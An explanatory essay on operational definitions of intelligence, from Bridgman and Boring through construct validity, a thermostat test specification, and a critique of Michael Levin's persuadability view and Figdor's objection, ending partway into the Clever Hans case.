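# Operational definitions of intelligence: stating the test before attributing cognition to a system

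## Operational definitions and the two errors in judging a system

An operational definition defines a term by the procedure used to decide whether, or how far, it applies. For example, "hungry" can be defined as "has not eaten for twelve hours", and "hard" as "scratches glass". Such definitions are most useful for common words whose application people dispute, such as "intelligent", "learns" and "wants". Biologists now apply these words to plants, single cells and networks of genes, and computer scientists apply them to software. Anyone judging such a claim can make two errors, crediting a system with an ability it lacks or denying it an ability it has. A good operational definition makes it possible to detect either error. The claims concern what a system can do; whether it experiences anything while doing it is a separate question.

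### Length, and what counts as measuring it

Operational definitions come from physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), the American physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him, and every known gauge broke down at those pressures. This gave him a practical reason to worry about definitions, because he had to devise new measures before he could say what pressure he had reached. He also thought Einstein had shown that physicists took it for granted that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not, without asking how anyone would find out.

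Bridgman (1927), in *The logic of modern physics*, proposed that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations by which one applies it. His main example is length. To measure a house, one lays a rod against it, marks where the far end falls, moves the rod along until its near end meets the mark, and counts how many times the rod fits. One must also guard against heat, which expands the rod, and gravity, which distorts it when it stands upright. To measure a moving street car, one can jump aboard with the rod, and as far as anyone knows the car then has the same length as at rest. One cannot jump aboard a star, but for very fast bodies Einstein used a different procedure, in which observers with synchronized clocks note where the two ends of the body are at one moment and then measure the distance between those places. Length measured this way changes with speed. On Bridgman's view,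 the two procedures define two different concepts with the same name.

Scale causes the same problem. A surveyor measures a large plot of land by taping one base line and sighting angles from its ends, which assumes that light travels in straight lines and that ordinary geometry holds. Bridgman called length measured with a rod "tactual" and length measured with light "optical". Astronomers have only optical length, and he concluded that a star's distance of 100,000 light years is a different kind of thing from a goal post's distance of 100 metres. At small scales, physicists calculate the spacing between planes of atoms in a crystal by putting X-ray data into an equation from the wave theory of light, rather than measuring it directly. Bridgman would let scientists use one word for all of these as long as the procedures agree wherever both are possible, but only as a convenience, and he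 warned that more accurate measurements might one day show that the results differ.

### Intelligence as a test score

Psychology had its own version four years earlier. In 1923 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "Intelligence is what the tests test." He called the definition narrow and meant it as a starting point, which he expected later observation to extend.

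Boring's evidence was that people keep roughly the same rank when they repeat a test or take a different one. The tests of the day were batteries of smaller tests, such as arithmetic or verbal relations, and people's ranks matched less closely between these smaller tests than between whole batteries. Boring inferred that each smaller test draws on a special ability plus a factor common to all of them, and he used the word "intelligence" only for the common factor. He compared it to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, which can be observed only through some machine.

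He noted that some army surgeons scored low but were still competent surgeons. He also did not yet count an animal's success in a maze or a puzzle box as a test of intelligence in his sense, because nobody had shown that such performances correlate with anything wider. The same caution applies whenever someone uses a test on a different kind of system, because the procedure may still work but no longer measure what it measured before.

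### Two objections and a reply

Operational definitions became standard in psychology. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, gives the usual classroom example of a researcher who cannot measure anger directly and so uses loudness of voice or blood pressure as its operational definition.

One objection from philosophers is that every new procedure would create a new concept. Anger measured by loudness and anger measured by blood pressure would be two different things, and anger measured by a questionnaire would be a third. Carl Hempel, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, thought this would leave science with endless concepts of length and temperature and no simple, unified account of nature. Bridgman answered that unity must be demonstrated rather than assumed. He has a point about the early stages of an inquiry, when nobody knows whether two tests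 with the same label measure the same thing, but he offers little help in deciding when they do.

The other objection is that a term means more than any one procedure can capture. If "anger" meant loudness, a cheerful singer would count as angry and a person furious in silence would not. Anyone who sees that these results are wrong already understands "anger" as something more than loudness. The philosopher Donald Gillies argued that if the procedure supplies the whole meaning, nobody can ask whether the procedure is any good, because it is correct by definition. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that equating meaning with operations, as he had done, was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

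This second objection is more serious for claims about cognition. If someone defines learning as any lasting change in response after repeated stimulation, then a door hinge that loosens with use has learned, and no experiment could show otherwise.

The best reply concedes that an operational definition does not give a term's complete meaning. Feest (2005) argues in *Operationism in psychology* that psychologists who offered such definitions were "partially and temporarily specifying their usage". They named the signs they would, for the time being, treat as evidence of what they wanted to study. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, defined hunger by the time since the last feeding but never denied that there was more to hunger. In an interview with The Psychologist, Feest gives the example of implicit memory, which affects what people do without their consciously recalling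 anything. A researcher who suspects it exists can start with a priming test, which checks whether an earlier encounter with a word affects a later response to it. The results may then lead to quite different tests.

A definition used as a tool can still be a bad one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that we should judge such a definition by whether it is satisfactory, since no fact would make it true. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies Carnap's four criteria: similarity to the everyday notion, exactness, fruitfulness for research, and simplicity. Chen's example of a failure is defining intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 metres, which is exact but has nothing to do with intelligence.

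### Several tests for one ability

If no single procedure fixes the meaning, a researcher needs a way to tell whether a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists call the degree to which it does construct validity, where a "construct" is the attribute supposed to lie behind the scores. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain the idea with an invented test, X. Scores on X correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) The correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs further defence, because X might instead measure academic ambition.

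So the researcher collects other results. X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .55 with how far painful shocks disrupt a person's thinking, and .68 with an established anxiety scale. Of four groups, patients with anxiety states score highest and psychopathic personalities lowest. The decisive evidence against the rival view that X measures ambition is that X has almost no correlation with social class, vocational aim or values, as a measure of ambition would be expected to have. None of these procedures defines anxiety, but together they support the claim because a theory of anxiety predicts both the correlations that appear and the ones that do not.

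Cronbach and Meehl also answer the question that Bridgman left open. They hold that two quite different procedures measure the same thing when known laws tie both to the same construct. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a room, although no thermometer could measure both, because one theory of heat connects them. The same theory explains why people stopped treating touch as the standard of hotness. They adopted the mercury column instead because it roughly agreed with touch and gave more regular results.

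Validity on this account comes in degrees, and sometimes one can put numbers to it. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose a test of creativity correlates .40 with knowledge of arithmetic, and suppose that creativity, as the researcher defines it, is independent of knowledge. Then at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant. If the test also correlates .60 with performance on a relevant laboratory puzzle, 36 per cent is a tentative lower bound on what it gets right, and the true share lies somewhere between 36 and 84 per cent. (Boring, who read a 60 per cent correlation as 60 per cent intelligence, had left out the squaring.)

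The method's weakness is that it needs a theory, and theories of new constructs are thin. Schimmack also complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow the procedure, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### The two errors, and the terms for testing them

Over-attribution means crediting a system with an ability it lacks, a false positive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes a 1944 study in which the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of three moving shapes. Almost everyone described the film in human terms, such as fighting or chasing. Under-attribution is the opposite mistake, a false negative. For example, a researcher might use an experiment badly designed for chimpanzees and wrongly conclude that they cannot tell what others see.

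A stricter standard of proof gives fewer false positives and more false negatives, and a looser one does the reverse. Under Morgan's Canon, an old rule in animal psychology, researchers should prefer the explanation that appeals to the "lower" mental faculty. Such a rule protects only against over-attribution, and it does so partly by allowing more under-attribution. Reducing both errors at once requires a test that better separates the candidate explanations.

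Part of the difficulty is that performance can differ from competence. Performance is what a system does on a given test, and competence is what it can do when nothing irrelevant hinders it. In a case from Cronbach and Meehl, a student who can do the mathematics but misreads the question performs below her competence. Coaching in the tricks of one particular test can create the opposite gap, with a pupil performing above her competence. Gignac and Szodorai (2024) build the distinction into *Defining intelligence*, which operationally defines intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to complete a new, standardized task with objectively correct answers. They stress "maximal" because people do not always use their full capacity. Measured intelligence correlates only about .45 with how much intellectual activity people typically take up.

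A control condition is a version of the test in which the claimed explanation and a rival one predict different results. For example, crows drop nuts onto roads. If they are using cars as nutcrackers, they should drop more nuts when cars approach, but if they drop nuts on any hard surface out of habit, the cars should make no difference. Without this comparison, the behaviour fits both explanations. The same behaviour can come from different mechanisms, and the philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it.

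The simplest forms of learning often come up in these disputes, both as abilities people attribute to a system and as alternative explanations for what looks like a more advanced ability. In habituation, a response weakens with repeated stimulation, as when a snail draws in its horns less each time someone taps the table. In sensitization, the response strengthens, as when a person startles more at the fifth bang than at the first. Classical conditioning, unlike these two, involves pairing stimuli. Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at the taste of food from the start, and after a sound had repeatedly come just before the food, they salivated at the sound alone.

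Sensitization does not require pairing, so experiments on conditioning need to control for it. An animal that has received many meals or shocks may respond more strongly to everything, including a sound. In the usual control, a second group receives the same number of sounds and the same number of meals or shocks, but at unrelated times. Researchers can infer conditioning only if the paired group responds more to the sound than the control group does.

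### The test specification

Between them, these authors make six demands of anyone who claims that a system thinks, learns or wants something, though none of them lists the demands together. A claim that meets all six has a complete test specification.

An operational definition should specify six things. The first is the system and its boundary, since an ability may belong to a whole arrangement and to none of its parts. The second is the ability or goal, defined clearly enough for others to accept or reject. The third is the interventions. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hold that to identify the mental state behind an action, one must determine what the animal would have done in different circumstances, which watching it in unchanged circumstances seldom shows. The fourth is the measure, with a scoring rule that does not depend on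 who does the scoring. The fifth is the most plausible rival explanation and the control condition that would distinguish it. The sixth is the result that would refute the claim, which the claimant has to name in advance. Cronbach and Meehl hold that a person who keeps getting negative results cannot keep claiming that a test reflects the construct.

Someone might claim that "the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees". An ordinary thermostat has a sensor, a dial, and a switch that turns a heater on when the sensor is colder than the dial setting and off when it is warmer.

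| Item | Entry for the thermostat |
|---|---|
| System and boundary | Thermostat, heater and the air around the sensor; the resident who turns the dial is outside |
| Ability or goal | Brings the temperature at the sensor back to 20 degrees after a disturbance |
| Interventions | Open a window; block the heater; turn the dial to 17; try to train the device |
| Measure | Temperature at the sensor, and the share of each hour for which the heater runs |
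| Rival explanation and control | The heater runs on a timer; an open window separates the two accounts |
| Refuting result | The temperature stays well below 20 while the heater, with capacity to spare, runs no more than before |

Even this case requires care in drawing the boundary. A warm hand on the sensor switches the heater off while the rest of the room goes cold. The system therefore regulates the temperature at the sensor, and it regulates the room's temperature only while the two match.

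Suppose it is 5 degrees outside, and the heater has been running for a third of each hour to keep the room at 20. Someone then opens a window, which doubles the rate at which the room loses heat. If a thermostat controls the heater, it runs for two thirds of each hour and the room returns to 20. If a timer controls it, it still runs for a third of each hour and the room settles at 12.5 degrees. The room's return to 20 favours the thermostat claim over its rival. If the window is opened wide enough to quadruple the original heat loss, the thermostat keeps the heater running without a break, but the room stays at only about 16 degrees. The heater's running time shows that the regulation works and that the heater is too small, whereas someone who looked at the temperature alone would conclude that the system had no goal of 20. This is a simple example of the difference between competence and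 performance.

When someone blocks the heater, the switch closes and stays closed, and the room cools towards 5 degrees. A person who wanted a warm room would shut the window or light a fire, but the thermostat can only switch on the heater and has no way to look for another means. If "wants" implies a choice of means, this result refutes the claim that the thermostat wants a warm room.

Turning the dial from 20 to 17 has a large effect for very little work. The system now counteracts the effect of open windows to keep the temperature near 17 degrees, as it did at 20, without any change to the wiring. This supports the use of goal language, because one stored number predicts what the system will do under many disturbances, and an outsider can find and change that number. Such facts are central for the biologist Michael Levin, who treats a claim of cognition as a claim about which methods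 of interaction work on a system. However, the number is still chosen by the resident and not by anything in the device.

A test of learning has to use a signal the thermostat can detect. If a bell rang before each of fifty cold draughts and then rang alone, the heater would not come on, but this would not show whether the thermostat can learn, because no part of it responds to sound. A fairer signal is a puff of slightly warm air on the sensor, too weak to work the switch. After fifty pairings with a draught, the puff alone still does nothing, because the device keeps no record of the order of events. Repeated draughts do not weaken or strengthen its response either. On this evidence the thermostat shows no conditioning, habituation or sensitization, and anyone who meant "wants" to include learning from experience has to withdraw the claim that it wants anything. The narrower claim, that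 the arrangement holds one temperature against disturbances by one means, is consistent with the results of all four interventions. Some newer household thermostats do record when people turn the dial and later make the change unprompted, but they are different systems, and a claim about them needs its own specification.

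## Levin's proposal: a claim of cognition is a claim about which methods work

Resetting the thermostat by its dial took almost no effort and no knowledge of the wiring. Michael Levin, who works on regeneration and bioengineering at Tufts University, thinks facts like these are the right basis for judging how much cognition a system has. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) argues that researchers have to try different ways of dealing with a system and see which gives them the most prediction and control for the least effort, because philosophers cannot settle the question by definition. Levin calls the approach TAME, after the initials of the title, and applies it to animals, tissues, robots and hybrids of living and engineered parts. In his view, it does not matter what a system is made of, or whether it evolved or was designed.

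### Four systems and what it takes to change them

"Persuadability" is Levin's term for the kind of tool that works best for deliberately changing a system's behaviour. He arranges these tools along an axis from physical force to rational argument and marks four points on it.

The mechanical clock is at one end. To make it run slower, someone has to alter the mechanism, for example by lengthening the pendulum. Nobody can reward a clock or reason with it, so the person has to know a good deal about how its parts work together.

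The next point is a simple homeostatic circuit, which holds some quantity near a stored value, as the thermostat does. The experimenter has to know how to read and rewrite the stored value, but not how the circuit will reach the new one. For example, a resident can turn the dial to 17 without knowing whether the boiler burns gas or oil.

Animals that learn come next. A dog's owner does not need to know where in the brain the dog stores its goals, because the dog makes the internal changes itself. The owner has to know what the dog can perceive and what it likes, and to reward it when it does the right thing.

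Human beings are at the far end because they can change their behaviour for a reason. A smoker may give up for good after a doctor explains what smoking does to the arteries. The doctor needs a shared language and an argument that bears on something the smoker already cares about. Her voice carries hardly any energy, and the smoker carries out the change. Levin distinguishes this from a signal that merely triggers a response, because the listener has to understand the argument. The same ability makes people vulnerable, since a sceptical or existential argument can leave them depressed.

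A system's place on the axis depends on how much prediction and control a method yields relative to the effort and knowledge it requires. Suppose people open and shut a window twenty times a day, and the resident wants a steady 17 degrees. If she works the heater by hand, she has to act at least forty times and judge each time how much heat the room needs. If she sets the thermostat's dial, she acts once. Talking to the thermostat takes even less effort but changes nothing. Levin warns against both crediting a thermostat with hopes and dreams, which adds no control, and treating a dog as clockwork, which requires tracking a hopeless amount of detail.

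The criterion goes wrong if it is taken literally as success divided by the effort and knowledge required. Predicting that a pigeon will be doing in one second what it is doing now takes almost no effort or knowledge, and the prediction is often right. Even modest success would then give a ratio that no serious method could match. It works better to fix the result, such as nine correct choices out of ten, and compare how much effort and knowledge each method needs to reach it. Even then, Levin doesn't say how to weigh effort against knowledge, so the comparison is clear only when one method is better by a wide margin.

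Levin also insists that the axis has no gaps. He asks where anyone would draw the line between a human brain with 5 per cent electronics and a robot with 5 per cent human brain cells, given that engineers could in principle build every mixture in between. This is a good reason to ask how much cognition a system has, and what kind, rather than whether it has any. But it does not show that the two ends differ only in degree, just as the lack of an exact number of grains at which sand becomes a heap does not make three grains a heap.

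### Cognitive claims as claims about protocols

In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (2025), Chis-Ciure and Levin state the idea without the axis. They hold that anyone who assesses a system's cognition is claiming that certain "interaction protocols" are effective on it, which only evidence can establish. They use "protocol" to mean a whole set of tools, from cybernetics (the study of self-regulating systems) to psychoanalysis, rather than the steps of a single experiment. On this account, "the dog can learn" means roughly that rewarding the dog in the right way will change what it does.

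Chis-Ciure and Levin reach this view through the problem of other minds, which is that nobody observes another person's thoughts directly, so people infer them from behaviour. They think an investigator faces the same problem with every other system, and has to infer the goals it might have from what it does.

In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin extends the account to mechanistic language. Someone who calls a cell a machine is proposing a set of tools, just like someone who calls it intelligent. An orthopaedic surgeon does well to treat a patient's body as a mechanical structure and work on it with hammers and chisels, but the same approach would not help a psychoanalyst. In Levin's view, neither of them has discovered what the patient really is. He asks researchers to always state which tools they propose to use on a system, so that others can see how well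 those tools work.

### The same goal by different means

Persuadability concerns what an outsider can do to a system. Levin and his colleagues draw on the American psychologist William James to describe what a system can do by itself. Fields and Levin (2022), in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, take as their motto a sentence they attribute to him: "Intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it." This definition suggests a test, which is to block a system's usual route to its goal and see whether it finds another.

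Levin gives the example of a dog separated by a fence from something it wants. To reach it, the dog must go round the fence, which at first takes it further away. An animal that only ever moved closer to its goal would stay pressed against the fence. Engineers call such a position a local optimum, because every small step from it makes things worse although a better position exists elsewhere. Levin treats the ability to escape local optima as a rough measure of intelligence. The thermostat does badly by this measure because it has only one way to reach its goal. Levin nevertheless calls such circuits the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity, meaning the simplest thing that has a goal.

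The dog moves through ordinary space, but James's definition does not mention movement. Fields and Levin define a space as a collection of states with some measure of the distance between them. DNA sequences form a space. ACGT and AGGA differ in two places, so the distance between them can be counted as two. The possible patterns of gene activity in a cell also form a space, as do the possible states of the body's chemistry (physiological space) and the possible shapes of a body, which biologists call morphospace. A system that changes its chemistry or shape is therefore moving through a space, and a researcher can ask whether it reaches the same state by different routes. On this view, an implanted insulin pump is a simple robot that navigates physiological space.

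The salamander's leg is Levin's standard example in morphospace. Wherever someone cuts the leg, the animal regrows the missing part and stops when the leg is complete. So the tissue reaches one end state from many starting points. That is less than James asked for, because the cells may use the same means each time. Chis-Ciure and Levin recognise this difference, and find it more impressive when a system reaches its goal by an unusual path than when it merely stops at the right point.

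People may well overlook such abilities. *Bioelectric networks* imagines humans with a kind of tongue facing into the bloodstream. They could taste their body chemistry from moment to moment and would find it natural to call the liver and kidneys clever.

A researcher who is free to choose the space could say that a marble in a bowl has the goal of reaching the bottom, because it comes to rest there from any starting point. If she glues a ridge across the bowl, the marble stops behind it, just as the dog would stop behind the fence if it failed the test. Fields and Levin accept that systems which only "roll down a hill" belong at the low end of the same spectrum as people. That does little harm if the researcher names the goal and the obstacle before the test. If she names them afterwards, she can call wherever the system ends up its goal, and no result would count against her claim.

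*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* also raises a logical objection, that researchers who define cognition by flexible behaviour make the link between the two true by definition, when they should have to discover it. James's definition has the same problem if someone uses it to infer what goes on inside a system. The cells of the salamander's leg may count as intelligent by his standard, but that doesn't show that they contain anything like a plan. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* makes the same point about animals, whose complex behaviour need not come from complex mechanisms.

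### The thermos, the mouse and the pigeon

The argument behind the protocol view has three premises, which Levin and his co-authors defend in different places.

1. A mental term belongs in the description of a system only if it improves prediction and control.
2. Systems differ in which methods of prediction and control work on them.
3. Only experiments can show which methods work on a given system.

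They therefore think that crediting a system with a mental ability means making a testable claim about which methods work on it.

Levin uses three examples to show that the rule guards against over-attribution as well as under-attribution. One is a thermos flask, which keeps soup hot and lemonade cold. Basic thermodynamics explains this behaviour, because insulation slows the flow of heat in either direction. A theory that the thermos knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold would predict nothing further and would not help anyone build a better flask, so it fails under the rule.

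The verdict is the opposite for a living mouse at the top of a hill. An observer can use Newton's laws to predict where a ball will roll. The mouse obeys the same laws, but to predict its path from them, the observer would need to know every force its muscles are about to exert. A model of what the mouse is trying to reach and how it finds its way predicts its path far better, with far less information.

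Training a pigeon takes far less work than controlling its neurons directly. Suppose someone wants a pigeon to tell videos of dance from videos of martial arts. To do this from the bottom up, she would have to connect equipment to individual neurons, read the visual signal from them, classify the video, and drive other neurons so that the bird walks to a button and presses it. Levin doubts that anyone now alive will see this done. She could instead train the pigeon with food, as people have trained animals for thousands of years without knowing anything about brains. If she refused on principle to treat the pigeon as a learner, she would give up the only method that works.

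Levin thinks that scientists often make this second mistake, and he blames Morgan's Canon. He also thinks the mistake does practical harm. For instance, he suspects that doctors might be able to train gene networks with timed drug doses in cases where they now consider only gene therapy.

All three examples are easy, however, because nobody believes that flasks have knowledge or that pigeons cannot learn. Comparing the effort each method takes is also only enough to pick the method, and a separate test has to establish which ability the method has revealed. If training succeeds, it shows that the pigeon can learn to respond differently to the two sets of videos, but not that it has learned the difference between dance and martial arts. The bird may be pecking whenever something on the screen moves fast. A trainer who only wants correct choices on these videos has no reason to care. To find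 out, she would have to show slow martial arts and fast dancing, which is a control condition in the sense of the test specification.

### Usefulness as evidence

The first premise resembles what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. A person who takes this stance treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. A chess player does this when she expects a computer to rescue its queen, although she has never seen the program. Levin describes persuadability as closely related to Dennett's stance, but more explicit about the engineering needed to predict and control a system in practice.

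Both ideas raise the question of whether usefulness is evidence that a system has an ability or replaces the claim that it has one. Levin's writings support both answers. In the 2022 paper, he explains that training animals works "because we correctly identified them as learning agents", which implies that there is a fact about whether they are. In the later essay, he writes that cognitive terms only propose a way of interacting with a system and make no claim about what it is.

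On the essay's view, "pigeons can learn" means only that training works on pigeons, so it cannot also explain why training works on them. If successful training is instead evidence that pigeons can learn, the claim can explain the success: something in the pigeon changes with experience and stays changed, and researchers can look for it. The essay's premises support only this second reading, because they state when someone is entitled to use a mental term, whereas its conclusion is about what the term means. Bridgman's first account of length overreached in the same way. Levin's case fits better with Feest's milder reading of operational definitions, which would treat successful protocols as provisional signs of an ability.

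A theory's usefulness can be misleading evidence that it is true. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the limits on the efficiency of heat engines while treating heat as a fluid, which it is not. His results were useful because part of his theory was right, and it took later work to find out which part. Similarly, a protocol's success may not show which part of the theory behind it is right.

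The phrase "most efficient" is also a problem. The most efficient way to get a sleeping child to bed is to carry her, but that doesn't mean she cannot understand a request. If the best available method determined a system's abilities, the child's abilities would depend on whether she was awake, and the pigeon would lose the capacity to learn once someone perfected the equipment for driving its neurons. Levin accepts that estimates will change with new data and new concepts, but here nothing about the pigeon would have changed. A safer approach is to tie an ability to whether a method works at all under fair conditions, and to treat efficiency as a reason for choosing one method over others.

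### Observers, disagreements and failed tests

Levin says that his estimates depend on the observer. Fields and Levin allow that several observers may propose different problems and levels of skill for the same system, and that these proposals may all be equally useful. Disagreements between observers may therefore seem impossible to settle.

A test can often settle a disagreement about which method will work. Suppose a dog will not sit on command. The trainer thinks it has not learned the command and proposes more rewards, while the vet thinks its hip hurts and proposes a painkiller. Both methods aim at the same behaviour, so if the dog sits promptly after a painkiller and no further training, the vet was right. Similarly, whether a hill is too steep to cycle up depends on who is cycling, but the question has an answer once someone names the cyclist. Such disagreements last only until the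 parties say what they want to change, how they will measure it and what resources they have.

Levin replies to the charge in much the same way. He denies that anything goes, and he asks researchers to tie each claim to a particular research effort. Chis-Ciure and Levin add that a cognitive description has to prove more fruitful for new research than the conventional one. This last standard is weak because fruitfulness may take decades to show, and two rival groups can each point to their own discoveries without any common way of counting them. Chis-Ciure and Levin try to supply a number with their measure of search efficiency, which compares the resources an organism uses to reach a goal with those a random search would need.

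A failed test is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the system may lack the ability or the experimenter may have chosen the wrong protocol. Sims (2023) describes a similar risk in research on organisms without neurons, where an experimenter who thinks in terms of animals may ignore the conditions in which the organism would show its abilities. Fields and Levin go further and call any estimate of a system's intelligence an IQ test for the observer. This is a fair warning against under-attribution, but someone who blames every failure on the observer and credits every success to the system makes the claim of cognition impossible to refute.

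The protocol formulation can avoid this if the claims stay narrow. The claim "Fifty pairings of a warm puff with a draught will make this thermostat respond to the puff alone" is false, whatever the observer's limitations. The claim "No protocol could train this thermostat" is much broader, and no finite number of failures proves it. A sceptic can still support it by examining the device and showing that no part of it could store a record of past events. This argument from mechanism is as good evidence as a behavioural test.

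The third premise therefore needs some qualification. It also assumes that researchers know which method they are using. Experiment alone does not decide whether the door hinge that loosens in use is being trained or wearing out, because one first needs a definition of training. Levin can answer that a theory of wear predicts everything the hinge does, so the language of training adds nothing, as with the thermos. That is correct, but it relies on already understanding how learning differs from wear. Some of the conceptual work he hoped to replace with experiments therefore has to come before them.

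### One axis and many methods

The second premise is true, but it does not imply that the methods can be ranked in a single order. The same person responds to all of them. A surgeon can reset her broken leg by force, a fever can raise her body's temperature set point, an advertising jingle can condition her, and a friend can talk her out of a bad investment. Her place on the axis therefore depends on which behaviour someone wants to change.

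The axis also mixes up how easily others can redirect a system with how well it pursues a goal, and an accurate answer about one may mislead about the other. A burglar determined to get into a house may try the door, then the windows, then the roof. He does well by James's definition, because he pursues one goal by many means, but no plea or argument will stop him. A gullible person may be easily talked out of any plan and also be bad at carrying out the plans he keeps.

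Comparative psychologists have a related complaint about ranking species on a single line. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, several species show exceptional skill in one domain and do poorly in others, and abilities such as tool use and following a pointing gesture evolved independently. If so, an animal's success with one method is weak evidence of how it will do with another. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* replaces the single line with a space of three axes, one of which measures the complexity of the computations behind tasks such as memory, learning and decision making.

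Levin anticipates part of this. He says that the axis is not a *scala naturae*, the old ladder of nature with humans at the top, and that "degree of cognition" is shorthand for a range of capacities. He adds a separate diagram for the size of a system's goals in space and time. He thinks a rat cannot care what will happen two months from now in the next town, while a person can devote a lifetime to the future of the planet.

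These concessions are sensible, but they leave the axis with little use. It orders the clock, the thermostat and the dog by how much an outsider has to know about their inner workings, and that order holds for those three. It is less clear that the order extends to humans, because changing someone's mind often requires knowing a great deal about what is already in it. The axis is a convenient way to introduce the idea, but for comparing actual systems, a list of which methods change which behaviours, and how much effort each takes, would be more informative than a single position.

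### Figdor's objection from evolution

In *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, the philosopher Carrie Figdor (2022) objects that Levin and others define abilities by what they do and disregard where they came from. She calls this a "freewheeling" use of functional terms. She criticizes, for example, definitions by which a bacterium makes decisions if it combines information from several sources and then acts.

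Biologists who compare species distinguish between a character and a phenotype. A character is a trait that different species can share, often because they inherited it from a common ancestor, and a phenotype is the form the trait takes in one species. A human canine tooth and a narwhal's tusk look nothing alike and do different jobs, but they are the same character. The eyes of mammals and flies are both used for seeing, and a shared gene plays a key role in how both develop, but as eyes they are different characters. So similar function is a poor guide to whether two species have the same trait. Figdor argues that the same must be true of cognitive abilities if they evolved. Functionalism is the view that a mental ability is defined by its role rather than its material. If Figdor is right, this view is compatible with evolution only in a restricted form, in which the roles evolve along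 with the structures that carry them out.

In *Individuating Cognitive Characters*, Figdor uses depth vision in the praying mantis, signalling between plant cells and memory in scrub jays to show how researchers could redefine abilities so that human beings no longer set the standard. She argues that researchers have to investigate whether two species share an ability and cannot infer the answer from a broad definition. She does not conclude that only animals can think.

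Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that their use of cognitive terms is not freewheeling, because each term must be justified by the discoveries and new practical abilities it leads to. This answers the accusation of carelessness but not Figdor's main question, which is whether a cell and a dog are exercising the same ability. Showing that training is useful on each of them separately does not settle that question.

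Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025) draw a different defence from the history of biology. In *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, they compare the study of cognition in simple organisms with the study of how development evolved. Biologists never agreed on a definition of development, and the prominent evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr thought it futile to look for the same genes except in closely related species. Then, in the 1980s, researchers found that fruit flies and many other animal groups share the *Hox* genes, a family of genes that helps lay out the body from head to tail. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims infer that sweeping scepticism about cognition in simple organisms may be premature. They add that finding common mechanisms is only a first step, since biologists then had to explain why animals with the same genes look so different.

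The comparison is encouraging, but it leaves out that the geneticists could recognise a *Hox* gene by a stretch of 180 base pairs in its DNA, whatever the gene did in a particular animal. Researchers who study cognition have no equally clear criterion. *Cognitive ontology in terms of cognitive homology* proposes that two capacities are the same if they arise from the same developmental mechanism. That would help with evolved organisms, but software and the engineered parts of Levin's hybrids have no evolutionary ancestry.

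Part of the dispute may be about words. Figdor (2023), in *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?*, grants that the engineering approach has as good a claim to the word "cognition" as the evolutionary one, but regards it as an open question whether biological material makes a difference to cognition. She also notes a problem with very broad definitions. Scrub jays can recall which food they stored, where and when, and researchers debate whether this is episodic memory, the kind people use to recall particular events in their past. If "memory" covers any internal change through which past experience alters later responses, then jays, people and robots all have it, and the debate cannot begin. Levin could reasonably reply that experiments on what the birds recall started the debate, and that the protocol view lets researchers design tests as narrow as those.

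Whether ancestry matters depends on what someone wants to do with the claim. An engineer who wants to know what can fly may put bats and dragonflies in one class, although their wings evolved separately. She goes wrong only if she assumes they are alike in other ways and looks for finger bones in a dragonfly's wing. Figdor's objection has force where Levin hopes to carry tools from one field to another. Pavlov extinguished a dog's response to a sound by repeating the sound without food, but the response partly returned after a rest. Conditioning a single cell or a network of genes would not by itself give a reason to expect the same recovery there, which would have to be tested in a further experiment.

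## Clever Hans and hidden-object tests for dogs

Animal psychologists have dealt with over-attribution and under-attribution for more than a century. Their best-known case of over-attribution is Hans, a horse that answered questions in a Berlin courtyard in 1904. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, had spent four years teaching him with a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots.

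Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, lists what the horse could apparently do. Hans gave most answers by tapping his right forefoot. When someone asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. He gave the factors of 28, told the time to the minute, spelled words using a table that assigned two numbers to each letter, and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. He also nodded for "yes" and fetched cloths of a named colour. Experienced teachers put him at the level of a 13- or 14-year-old. His owner, von Osten, charged no admission, and Hans answered other people when von Osten was away, so simple fraud seemed unlikely.

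### The commission's search for tricks

In September 1904 thirteen men, among them a circus manager, a zoo director and two professors, met to find out whether anyone was helping the horse on purpose. One man watched the head of the horse's owner, von Osten, another watched his eyes and others his hands. The circus manager, Paul Busch, watched his behaviour as a whole, and none of the men saw a signal.

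In another test, von Osten stood back to back with a different questioner and bent forward so that Hans could not see him. Hans still made very few mistakes, so von Osten was probably not supplying the answers, but the new questioner knew them too. In five other tests, a man told Hans a number while von Osten was indoors. The man then left, and von Osten came back and asked Hans to do a calculation with that number. Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the result. Pfungst later suggested that Hans may have been responding to an onlooker who still had the original number in mind.

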